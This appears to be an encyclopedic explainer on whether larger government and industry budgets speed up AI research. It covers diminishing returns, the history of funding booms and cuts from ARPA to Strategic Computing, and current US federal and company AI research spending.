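# Government and industry funding of AI research, and whether more money speeds up progress as easy discoveries run out

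## What it means for money to speed up AI research

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) is the search for ways to make computers do work that otherwise takes human intelligence, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or writing a program. Governments and companies have funded it since the 1950s, and their budgets have become vastly larger in recent years. Supporters of larger budgets usually argue that more money will bring results sooner, while critics usually argue that a field's easier discoveries run out, so the same amount of progress costs more and more.

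More money can speed up research in one sense but not in another. A field may get further with a larger budget than it would have with a smaller one, yet be advancing no faster ten years later than it was before.

### What AI researchers try to improve

The core of a modern AI system is a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. During training, a computer works through huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the numbers slightly each time the model gets something wrong. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for a computer, and in AI research the word mostly refers to procedures for training and running models. Compute means computing power, including both the chips and the calculations they perform.

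A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers give to many models to compare them. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to *AI software progress*, a collection of analyses by Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index.

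Developers can make a model more capable by training it with more compute or by finding better algorithms. Researchers measure improvements in algorithms by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches the old result with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a company that doubles both has four times as much effective compute.

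Better methods can therefore substitute for a lot of hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after a rival company's Grok 4 and achieved similar performance with roughly a fifth of the training computation. This comparison covers only the training of the two models, not what each company had already spent on research, and the discoveries that make a training run cheaper can themselves be expensive.

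### Which spending counts as research

Statisticians in many countries count research spending using the *Frascati Manual 2015*, a handbook from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It divides research and development into three types. Basic research seeks new knowledge without any particular application in view, as when a mathematician studies why training AI models works as well as it does. Applied research seeks new knowledge with a practical aim, such as a training method that makes models better at medical questions. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to create or improve a product or process, as when engineers build that method into the next version of a chatbot.

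The OECD warns against reading these as stages that start with basic research and end with products. Development can inform basic research, and basic research can lead straight to a product.

The handbook also excludes copying or reverse-engineering a competitor's product, as well as routine data processing that isn't part of a project to develop new methods. This boundary is hard to apply to AI companies, because they may use the same chips to run experiments and to answer customers' questions. "Research spending" here means money spent on finding new methods and building new systems. It differs from private investment, the money that investors put into AI companies, because companies spend only part of that money on research. It also differs from capital expenditure, the spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres, because both researchers and customers use those assets.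 News reports often confuse these three figures, even though the gaps between them are large.

### From budget to capability

A budget pays for compute and researchers' time. Together these make up research effort, the real quantity of work and experiments. Research effort yields discoveries, which raise algorithmic efficiency. That efficiency and the compute for the final training run then determine how capable the new model is. Some of the effect of extra money can be lost at each step. Cunningham and colleagues build their economic model of AI progress on much the same sequence.

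Research effort grows only to the extent that spending grows faster than the prices of what it buys. If a laboratory's budget grows by 50 per cent while researchers and computing power become 20 per cent more expensive, its research effort grows by 25 per cent. When many companies compete for the same few hundred specialists, much of a budget increase can go to higher salaries. It helps funders that a given amount of compute rapidly becomes cheaper, though wages do not. Cunningham and colleagues point out that because of this difference, no existing price index suits AI research, so even someone with a company's exact spending figures could not tell how fast its research effort is growing.

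**Researchers duplicate each other's work.** Two teams looking for the same improvement may both find it, and the second success adds little. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) presents an influential model of economic growth that allows for twice as many researchers at a given moment making less than twice as many distinct discoveries.

Economists measure the effect of extra research effort with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another. If one per cent more research effort brings 0.7 per cent more discoveries a year, the elasticity is 0.7, and doubling the effort raises the yearly number of discoveries by about 62 per cent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on very fast technological change, offers a cautious guess that a hundredfold increase in research effort within one year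 would speed research up about thirtyfold, which corresponds to an elasticity of roughly three quarters. Besides duplicating work, large teams have to divide it, coordinate it and combine the results. An Epoch AI report of July 2026 argues that these tasks could limit progress even with millions of automated researchers.

According to the low-hanging fruit argument, researchers find a field's easiest discoveries first, so each later one costs more. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) describes economic growth as the number of effective researchers multiplied by what each achieves, with the amount each achieves falling as the number of researchers rises.

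Spending more on one input may not speed up research if another is in short supply. If every experiment needed one researcher and eight chips, a laboratory with 100 researchers and 800 chips would gain nothing by hiring another 100 people. In practice, researchers who are short of chips can choose their experiments more carefully, but some experiments can't be done with only a few chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the example of methods for spreading a training run over many chips. Testing these methods may not require training a whole model, but it does require many chips. A laboratory can also run short of data, or of compute for the final training run, and may then be unable to use good new methods at full scale.

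A shortage of one input slows research more when other inputs are poor substitutes for it. If they substitute badly, the slowest part of the work sets the speed of the whole. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that, under automation, tasks that do not speed up take a growing share of the effective cost of research, until they determine the pace of overall progress.

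Losses along the chain multiply. If one per cent more money buys 0.8 per cent more research effort, and one per cent more effort brings 0.7 per cent more discoveries, then one per cent more money brings only 0.56 per cent more discoveries. An elasticity of 0.56 still means that extra money brings more discoveries. Jones (2021) stresses in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that, unlike most things money buys, an idea can be used by any number of people at the same time without being used up. A million workers need a million computers, but someone has to write the spreadsheet program only once. Similarly, developers can use a better training method in every later model.

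### Level, pace and sustained pace

The claim that money speeds up AI research can mean three things. The first is that a larger budget takes the field further by some date than a smaller one would have. The second is that it raises the percentage by which the field improves each year. The third is that the field can sustain this higher rate without budgets that keep growing. People debating research funding often conclude that all three are true because the first is.

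An imaginary field shows how the answers can differ. Its efficiency score starts at 100, and every million dollars of research adds one point, however advanced the field already is. Prices stay fixed and nobody duplicates anyone's work. In the first year, a budget of 10 million dollars raises the score from 100 to 110, a gain of 10 per cent. The same budget adds another ten points in the second year, but that is a gain of only 9.1 per cent. Each point still costs a million dollars, but doubling the score from 100 to 200 costs 100 million, and doubling it again to 400 costs 200 million.

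| Yearly budget | Pace in year 1 | Pace in year 10 | Pace in year 20 | Score after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million, flat | 10% | 5.3% | 3.4% | 300 |
| 20 million, flat | 20% | 7.1% | 4.2% | 500 |
| 10 million at first, growing 10% a year | 10% | 10% | 10% | 673 |
| 20 million at first, growing 10% a year | 20% | 12.7% | 10.9% | 1,245 |

Doubling the flat budget immediately doubles the pace, from 10 to 20 per cent. By the sixth year the pace is back at 10 per cent and still falling, even though the budget remains doubled. After twenty years, the score is 500 instead of 300. Keeping the pace at 10 per cent requires a budget that grows by 10 per cent a year, reaching 61 million dollars by the twentieth year. A one-off doubling on top of this growth again speeds up progress only temporarily, but the score approaches twice what it would otherwise have been.

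A doubling that lasts only one year achieves even less. Added to the growing budget, it puts the field ten points ahead permanently. That lead is 9 per cent after the first year but only 1.5 per cent after the twentieth, and in the second year the pace falls below 10 per cent. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), which simulates a whole economy, shows the same pattern. In its simulation, a permanent increase in the share of savings that goes to research raises growth at first, before growth returns to its old path. A temporary increase raises growth, then lowers it by a matching amount, and has no lasting effect.

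Income per person in the United States grew by a steady 1.8 per cent a year for some 125 years, but Jones argues that this seemingly constant rate came from a long series of temporary boosts, including increases in research and education. Between 1950 and 1993, the share of workers doing research roughly tripled, and people spent far longer in education. By his accounting, these increases explain more than 80 per cent of growth in that period. They cannot continue for ever, because the share of people doing research has to level off at some point. Similarly, a steady pace of AI progress while budgets are rising fast is weak evidence about the pace after they stop rising.

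Whether a field can sustain its pace depends mainly on how much existing knowledge helps researchers make new discoveries, which economists express in a formula for the production of ideas. Suppose a field's efficiency doubles while its research effort stays the same. If the yearly gain in points also doubles, because new tools and insights make the search easier, the percentage pace holds steady. If the gain more than doubles, progress accelerates without any extra effort, and if it less than doubles, the pace falls. Past discoveries in the imaginary field give no help at all, which makes it a fairly pessimistic case. Some growth theories make the more hopeful assumption that the gain exactly doubles, so that a permanently larger research effort means permanently faster growth. Jones rejects these theories because research effort has risen a great deal and American growth has not.

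If that is right, research effort must keep growing to sustain the pace of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that, in this kind of model, a fixed population of automated researchers cannot sustain exponential growth either. But effort can grow without a larger budget. When compute becomes cheaper, the same money pays for more experiments each year, and if AI systems became more efficient, it would also pay for more automated researchers. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for the extreme case in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input.

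## Who paid for AI research from the 1950s to 2011, and what the funding booms produced

Between the 1950s and 2011, funders of AI research raised their budgets sharply several times and cut them several times. These swings are the longest record of what happens to the field when funding rises and falls, though they weren't designed as an experiment. The early sums look tiny today, partly because of inflation. At US consumer prices, a dollar in 1965 bought about as much as ten or eleven dollars do now, and a dollar in 1985 about as much as three.

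### Small grants, then ARPA

The Rockefeller Foundation paid $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US support for computing. Companies paid for the employees they sent. The Air Force financed the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in mathematical logic and is regarded by many as the first successful AI program. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started in 1957 with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. Within a few years, this handful of people had shown that computers could reason with symbols as well as calculate, and McCarthy had created LISP, a programming language that influenced many later ones. IBM, whose researchers had helped found the field, lost interest around 1960.

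AI funding grew after 1962, when the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, called DARPA from 1972), part of the US Defense Department, opened an office for computing. ARPA supplied most of the country's AI money from the 1960s to the 1990s, at first mainly to MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Project MAC at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million yearly budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Federal research funding as a whole followed a similar pattern. Military agencies supplied about 80 per cent of it in the 1950s, according to Communications of the ACM, and a disproportionate amount went to MIT and Stanford.

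*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's largest AI programme, describes how loosely the agency controlled its grants. It could approve a proposal within weeks. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon recalled of one ARPA grant, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with". J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of the computing office, apparently reviewed the Project MAC proposal alone and later went to MIT to direct the project.

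Researchers promised a great deal in return for funding. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the creators of the Logic Theorist, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Many of the celebrated programs of the 1960s worked only in simplified settings, such as a table of coloured blocks, and their methods failed on larger problems. The lasting results were less spectacular. The funding paid to train a generation of researchers, and a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute produced planning methods that remained in use after the project ended. The same office also paid for early work on computer graphics and on time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once.

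### Two critical reports and the cuts that followed

Machine translation was the first part of the field to lose its funding. US agencies had paid for it since the mid-1950s, mainly to read Russian documents, and in 1964 they set up a committee, ALPAC, to review the results. Its 1966 report, the National Academies' *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, put ten years of spending at "some $20 million". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, concluded from the committee's own appendix that US research on machine translation had probably received closer to $12–13 million. The larger figure included conferences, linguistic research for other purposes and, apparently, a lot of computer equipment.

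The committee compared machine translation with human translation and found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The Air Force's machine system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because people had to correct and produce the text afterwards, whereas outside contractors could deliver one in as little as 65 days. The committee saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation. Hutchins accepts that the machine translations were poor, but he criticizes the committee for considering only the needs of the US government and for comparing systems working on unprepared scientific text with a 1954 demonstration built around a few chosen sentences.

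According to Hutchins's *Machine Translation*, the report ended most research funding for the next decade, but some of the decline had come earlier. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had stopped in 1962, and Georgetown University's had received no funding after 1963. One at the University of Texas continued until 1975. The funded research still produced useful results. By using computers to analyse ordinary sentences, researchers discovered that a reasonable grammar allowed far more readings of a sentence than any speaker notices, which changed how linguists thought about syntax. One of the prototypes that the committee criticised was also a forerunner of Systran, which became a widely used commercial translation system.

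In Britain, a Science Research Council grant helped establish Edinburgh University's AI department in the 1960s. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) reports that by the early 1970s the council doubted that the field was delivering what it had promised. Edinburgh was also pressing for an expensive American computer, according to an introduction to a copy of Lighthill (1973) in *Lighthill Report*. The council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside AI, for an unbiased view. He was sceptical of the whole field, especially robotics, and credited AI's successes to older disciplines. British support then shrank to a few universities until the 1980s.

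American cuts in the 1970s were milder than their reputation, and researchers lost freedom more than income. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. Congress repealed the rule a year later, but the department continued to favor such research. Lighthill's report prompted a US review and, by one account, led DARPA to move money out of robotics, though Saul Amarel, who later ran the agency's computing office, maintained that it had no effect in the United States. Under George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, the computing office's total budget stagnated, and the share spent on basic rather than applied research fell from about 60% to roughly 40%.

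DARPA did end one large project outright. In 1971 it committed $3 million a year for five years to developing computers that could understand speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A committee under John Pierce, who had also chaired ALPAC, had advised against it. HARPY, a system built at Carnegie Mellon, came close to the original goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had agreed in advance how to test it. DARPA's managers disagreed about whether the project had succeeded, and they dropped the planned second phase.

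### The boom of the 1980s

Funding returned on a much larger scale after 1981, when Japan's trade ministry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers with human-like intelligence. The Japanese government spent somewhat over 50 billion yen on the project, or about 400 million dollars at the time. Its researchers built parallel computers, which divide a task among many processors, to run programs written in formal logic, but few customers wanted the machines. Roland and Shiman credit the project with strengthening Japan's computer research but find that the American lead in AI and software grew over the same decade.

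Japan's announcement frightened other governments into spending. Britain started the Alvey programme in 1983 with a budget of about £350 million over five years. The government paid £200 million and companies paid the rest. Alvey covered chips and software engineering as well as AI. It revived British university groups after the lean 1970s but did little to halt the decline of the country's computer manufacturers.

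The United States responded with DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which spent $1.0 billion between 1983 and 1993, again on chips and new computer designs as well as AI. DARPA promised the armed forces a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles. It also aimed for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, that could hold 30,000 rules and apply 12,000 a second. Existing systems held about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second.

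The results varied by field. Speech recognition and the handling of written English met or exceeded their targets, and by the end DARPA's contractors had systems that recognised 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker. Expert systems and computer vision were the most disappointing. DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant, though related work on self-driving cars continued at Carnegie Mellon. The Navy put two planning systems to use, and another product, a scheduling program called DART, helped move troops and equipment for the Gulf War of 1990–91. A former ARPA director reportedly said that DART alone had justified all the agency's spending on AI, but he had an interest in defending that spending, and no published accounts show how he reached that judgment.

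The National Research Council reports that federal funding for AI research, including Strategic Computing, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and that the share spent on applied research rose from 58 to 69 per cent. Private money followed. Companies hired students out of graduate school, and new firms sold expert systems, tools for building them and expensive computers designed to run LISP. The computer maker Digital Equipment estimated that one expert system, which worked out what parts each customer's order needed, saved it $40 million a year.

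Two of these firms, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, had close ties to Stanford and won initial DARPA contracts of $1.8 million and $1.3 million. Each was supposed to build a general tool that a customer could fill with the rules of any trade, but neither succeeded. Collecting rules was slow (an earlier medical system had taken 20 person-years to acquire 475), and a small change in knowledge or practice could make a finished system useless. Meanwhile, ordinary workstations became good enough to destroy the market for LISP machines.

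Investors left, and DARPA's budget for information sciences, which included its remaining basic research in AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. But customers kept the products that worked. A 1997 review estimated that more than 12,000 expert systems were in use, in a North American market worth about $250 million a year. US patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to over 900 in 1996, partly because rules on patenting algorithms had loosened.

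### Neural networks on small budgets

Neural networks, the approach behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems, received little of this money. They are models made of many simple connected units, loosely inspired by nerve cells, and they learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The US Navy supported early versions in the late 1950s. Interest then declined, especially after Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 on what the simplest networks could not compute. Neural networks became popular again in the late 1980s and influenced Strategic Computing for a time, but Roland and Shiman report that the enthusiasm faded before the programme ended.

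Canada was a partial exception. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which depends largely on public money, helped bring Geoffrey Hinton to Toronto in 1987. From 2004 it funded a programme under Hinton, with a budget of a few hundred thousand dollars a year, that kept researchers in several countries in touch. In 2012, Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network. They trained it with a method known since the 1980s, using more than a million labelled pictures and graphics chips made for video games.

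The Canadian programme's success is weak evidence that small grants beat big programmes, because people remember it for having worked and no one has counted the small grants of the same years that failed. Canada was also not the only source of support. *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America’s AI superiority*, an opinion article by two University of Chicago professors, credits systems such as ChatGPT to university research that the US National Science Foundation paid for, though it does not trace particular grants to particular results.

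DARPA also had successes in the 2000s with larger, more directed projects. In *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) credit DARPA's Grand Challenges, a series of robot vehicle contests, with producing the first self-driving cars, and another DARPA project with producing Apple's Siri.

The history better supports the narrower point that funders were bad at predicting which approach would win. The speech-recognition method that eventually reached the market came from statistics. When two graduate students took it up at Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s, most AI researchers there had a low opinion of it. The National Research Council concludes that funders should support competing approaches, even those outside the mainstream.

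### From government money to business money

While AI went through these swings, business replaced the federal government as the main funder of American research and development. In 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the federal government paid for nearly two-thirds of the country's research and development, according to War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026). By 2023 its share was below a fifth, and business paid for roughly three-quarters. Defence fell from about 85 per cent of federal research spending in the Sputnik era to about half today, largely because civilian spending, above all on medical research, has grown.

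Computer research shifted early from government to industry funding. Roland and Shiman estimate that the federal government paid for about two-thirds of American computer research in the 1950s, half by 1965, a quarter by the mid-1970s and 15 per cent by 1979. This does not necessarily mean that federal spending fell, since much of the change came from the growth of a commercial industry with its own laboratories.

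Those laboratories mostly did a different kind of work. University research in computing still got the vast majority of its money from the federal government, as the National Research Council points out, and so did most American AI research. AI remained largely publicly funded for several decades, while the computer industry around it increasingly relied on private money. Companies paid to make computers faster and cheaper for customers who had no interest in AI, and AI researchers benefited without paying for that work.

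### Did progress follow the money?

In today's prices, the programmes of the 1980s were of a different order from anything before them.

| Programme | Who paid | Amount at the time | Rough value in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | Rockefeller Foundation | $7,500 | 90,000 |
| Machine translation, mid-1950s to mid-1960s | US agencies | $12–20 million | 130–220 million |
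| AI within Project MAC, 1960s | ARPA | $0.8 million a year | 8 million a year |
| Speech understanding, 1971–76 | DARPA | $15 million | 110 million |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Japanese government | over ¥50 billion | 1 billion |
| Alvey, 1983–88 | British government and companies | £350 million | 1.5 billion |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | DARPA | $1.0 billion | 2.7 billion |

Results did not grow in proportion to funding. The few researchers working between 1955 and 1962 founded the field with very little money, while Strategic Computing, which cost about 30,000 times as much as the Dartmouth grant after adjusting for inflation, missed its main goal. This is consistent with the low-hanging fruit argument, but it could also have happened because the programmes of the 1980s chose the wrong methods or needed more powerful computers than were available.

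Those who think progress followed money can cite ARPA's role in building the field. Without ARPA there would have been far fewer AI researchers in 1980, and perhaps no separate discipline. Work slowed for about a decade after funders withdrew from American machine translation and from British AI. When DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984, its contractors reached ambitious targets. Supporters of this view can also argue that critics judged the booms wasteful too soon, since research from the 1960s and 1970s was still turning into products in the 1990s.

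A competing explanation is that the ideas needed cheaper computers and more data. Speech recognition is the best evidence for it. James and Janet Baker, the two Carnegie Mellon students, took their statistical method to IBM in 1975. They built a program there with a 1,000-word vocabulary, but a large IBM computer needed about an hour to work out a single sentence. If the sentence took four seconds to say, the computer was about 900 times too slow. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a common rule of thumb for the period, closing that gap would take about 20 years. The Bakers' company, Dragon Systems, released a program for ordinary continuous speech on personal computers in 1997.

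The close match is partly luck. The method had improved, desktop computers differ from mainframes, and the 1997 program had a vocabulary of 23,000 words. DARPA contracts also helped support Dragon from 1986. Even so, it's hard to see how any research budget could have put that product on sale in 1980. Neural networks followed a similar pattern, as a training method from the 1980s became much more useful once fast graphics chips and a million labelled pictures were available.

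Better hardware wasn't enough by itself, however. Strategic Computing gave vision researchers far more computing power than they had ever had, but vision gained the least from it. Their machines could take in the data, but nobody had an algorithm that could reliably interpret it. Many programs of the 1960s had failed for a related reason. They searched through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences grows exponentially as problems get longer. If each step multiplies the possibilities by ten, a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. Researchers had to invent methods that avoided most of the search.

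The National Research Council notes that the federal government also financed most of the early digital computers in the United States. Waiting for better computers therefore partly meant waiting for other public research. Fikes and Garvey, who reviewed several decades of work on automated reasoning and planning, name both DARPA's funding and improved computing among the causes of progress. The two explanations are compatible if funding produced ideas and cheap computing later made them useful. In that case, a larger budget in 1975 might have produced more ideas by 1980 without making any product arrive sooner.

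We can't tell from this history how much each contributed, because there are only about half a dozen episodes and they overlap. Funders also gave more when the field looked promising and less when it disappointed, so a boom that came before good results may only show that funders anticipated those results. The translation projects that closed before the ALPAC report suggest that the same is true of cuts.

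The steady improvement of computers is an even greater difficulty. Federal funding for AI, adjusted for inflation, a little more than doubled between 1984 and 1988, while the computing power a dollar could buy quadrupled, by the same rule of thumb. Anything researchers achieved in those years could have come from more funding or from better computers, and budgets never rose for long without computers also improving.

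Comparing two branches of AI that had the same computers but different funding would get around this. Speech and translation are hard to compare this way because translation also benefited from money spent on speech. IBM kept working on speech after DARPA stopped funding it in 1976, while American translation research had lost most of its support. Around 1990, researchers from IBM's speech group applied their statistical methods to translation, producing one of its largest advances.

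## Public and private spending on AI research today

The US government now spends more on AI research in a year than DARPA's Strategic Computing programme cost over a decade, after adjusting for inflation. Companies spend about twenty to several hundred times as much as the government, depending on which published figures one compares. Official statistics on AI research start only in 2019, so nobody can make the same comparison for 2012 to 2018.

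### The federal research budget

The official US figures come from NITRD, a federal programme that coordinates research on computing. Since the budget request for fiscal 2020, it has collected each agency's AI research figures under a common definition. US fiscal years start in October, so fiscal 2025 ended in September 2025. There are several figures for the same year because the President requests one sum, Congress enacts another, and agencies later report what they ended up with.

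The 2021 figure below comes from NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* and the 2022 figure from FedScoop. The newest figures come from the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), which NSTC, a White House council, published in May. The rest come from NITRD and the council's previous edition, the *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024). The non-defence totals from 2023 onwards are the full totals minus the rows for DARPA and the armed forces.

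| Fiscal year | Federal AI research, $ billion | Without defence, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, core AI programmes only | – | 0.9 |
| 2022, requested | – | 1.7 |
| 2023, actual | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 2024, enacted | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 2024, actual | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 2025, requested | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 2025, estimated | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 2026, requested | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Spending in the middle column nearly doubles in the year after 2022, but almost half of that increase comes from a change in counting. Federal Budget IQ's *R&D in IT and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the report for fiscal 2023 was the first to include all unclassified defence programmes.

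The two amounts for 2024 differ by more than $900 million. Some of the difference is probably real extra spending, since the council says agencies tend to fund more research in high-priority areas than the President requested. But about half of the difference is in projects that are mainly about something other than AI. Agencies have to judge what share of each such project counts as AI research, and a more generous judgment raises the total without any new research.

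About $2.4 billion of the $4.2 billion budget for 2025 went to programmes mainly about AI, such as research on machine learning or computer vision. The other $1.8 billion was the AI share of mixed projects, which covered robots, cybersecurity, large datasets and other subjects. The National Institutes of Health was the biggest funder of AI research, with almost $1.3 billion, and more than three-quarters of that went to mixed projects. A project that uses AI to search medical records won't necessarily lead to better AI models. The $2.4 billion is therefore the more relevant figure for judging whether money speeds up AI progress, though even that includes AI research for farming and veterans' health care.

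The administration's request for AI research funding in fiscal 2026 was a third below the 2025 estimate. According to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025), the administration asked Congress to keep funding for AI and quantum research level while cutting the National Science Foundation (NSF) by more than half. The council's tables show otherwise, at least for the NSF, whose AI research funding would have fallen from $890 million to $517 million. Congress gave the NSF $8.75 billion rather than the $3.9 billion requested, so the final amount for AI will probably be higher than the request. In July 2026, however, lawmakers were still asking why the NSF was holding up nearly $1 billion in grants.

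### The $32 billion target

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged Congress to double spending on non-defence AI research every year, reaching $16 billion in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in fiscal 2026. This implies a starting point of $2 billion in 2022, close to the $1.7 billion that the President requested for that year. The actual budget in 2025 was about a fifth of that year's target. The 2026 request for non-defence research was $2.2 billion, or 7 per cent of the target.

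*Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares the target with "roughly $3.3 billion" of spending on non-defence research in 2025. The figure is correct, but apparently by coincidence. NITRD published $3.3 billion as the President's request for that year and described its figures as non-defence, although they included about $0.7 billion for DARPA and the armed forces. Agencies then received more than the President had requested, and the newer estimate, excluding defence, is also $3.3 billion.

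The $32 billion target for AI was very ambitious. All federal research and development, civilian and military, came to an estimated $192 billion in fiscal 2025, according to CRS's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. AI's share was about 2 per cent, and the target would have raised it to about 17 per cent. Without a larger overall budget, Congress would have had to make deep cuts elsewhere.

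### Defence research, contracts and the $5 billion pledge

The Defense Department spent about $850 million on unclassified AI research in fiscal 2025, including $324 million through DARPA. It spent about the same amount in fiscal 2022, according to the figures in CRA (2022), a summary by an association of computing researchers. If the two counts are comparable, this spending fell after inflation over those three years, while private spending soared. Neither total includes classified research, the size of which is secret.

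*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers 1,743 federal contracts that mention AI in their descriptions and took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, compared with $675 million in the previous batch, which spanned about 20 months. The contracts had a potential value of $91.8 billion, and defence accounted for 98.9 per cent of that potential value.

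These sums mostly measure purchases, and a ministry that buys a finished AI product isn't paying for research in the usual sense. The method also counts the whole value of any contract that mentions AI, even if AI is a small part of the work. Potential value is even weaker evidence because it is what agencies would pay if they used every option, and most of it belongs to contracts under which they negotiate a price for each order.

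At a hearing in July 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, pledged $5 billion to promote AI in science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will pay for research awards, scientific datasets and research facilities. It will come from the budgets of the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and Kratsios said at the same hearing that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027, so the pledge is largely a decision about how to divide a shrinking budget. It should not be added to the $4.2 billion total, because that total may already include some of the same money and because a grant to use AI in chemistry, for example, is mainly a grant for chemistry.

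### What companies spend

Investors put more than $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024, according to CSIS. 金融界's *IPO前“烧钱”不停，曝OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, puts two later funding rounds at $122 billion for OpenAI, in early 2026, and $65 billion for Anthropic. Companies may take years to spend such sums. OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March 2026.

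Capital expenditure is even larger. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the companies with the biggest data centres expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026, including leases, power contracts and maintenance of existing systems. Epoch AI uses a broader count and finds that AI capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year. It also estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to developers of frontier models.

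The best figure for research itself comes from an official survey of American companies, which the St. Louis Fed's *The Changing Face of U.S. Corporate R&D Investment* (2026) analyses. AI made up 9 per cent of company research spending in 2023, up from about 3 per cent in 2019, according to EconoTimes' *US businesses fund larger share of corporate research spending* (2026). Gowder's *Growth in real business R&D expenditures comes to a halt in 2023* reports that company research spending grew by 4 per cent, or $29 billion, in 2023, which implies a total of roughly $700–800 billion. Nine per cent of that is $63–72 billion. The same method gives something like $15 billion for 2019, so company spending on AI research roughly quadrupled in four years.

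Companies classify their own projects in this survey, and the categories overlap, so a company can count the design of an AI chip as research on both AI and nanotechnology. Companies also have some reason to describe ordinary software work as AI when AI appeals to investors, so part of the growth may be relabelling.

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to audited documents seen by Zitron (2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*). About $19 billion of this went to research and nearly $6 billion to sales and marketing. OpenAI's net loss was about $39 billion, but it is a poor measure of spending because some $30 billion of it was an accounting charge linked to the company's rising value.

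OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research in the first quarter of 2026, well above its revenue of $5.7 billion, according to a report by The Information relayed in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026). At that rate, the company spends as much every month as Strategic Computing did in ten years, in today's prices. OpenAI's research spending covers training models as well as looking for new methods.

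In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, up from $433 million for the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The third-quarter figure exceeds the $8.945 billion for the whole first half of 2026 reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

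Anthropic's $10 billion overstates its research spending because it also covers the computers that serve paying customers. It also overstates the growth in computing power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company bought a lot of compute under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under long-term ones.

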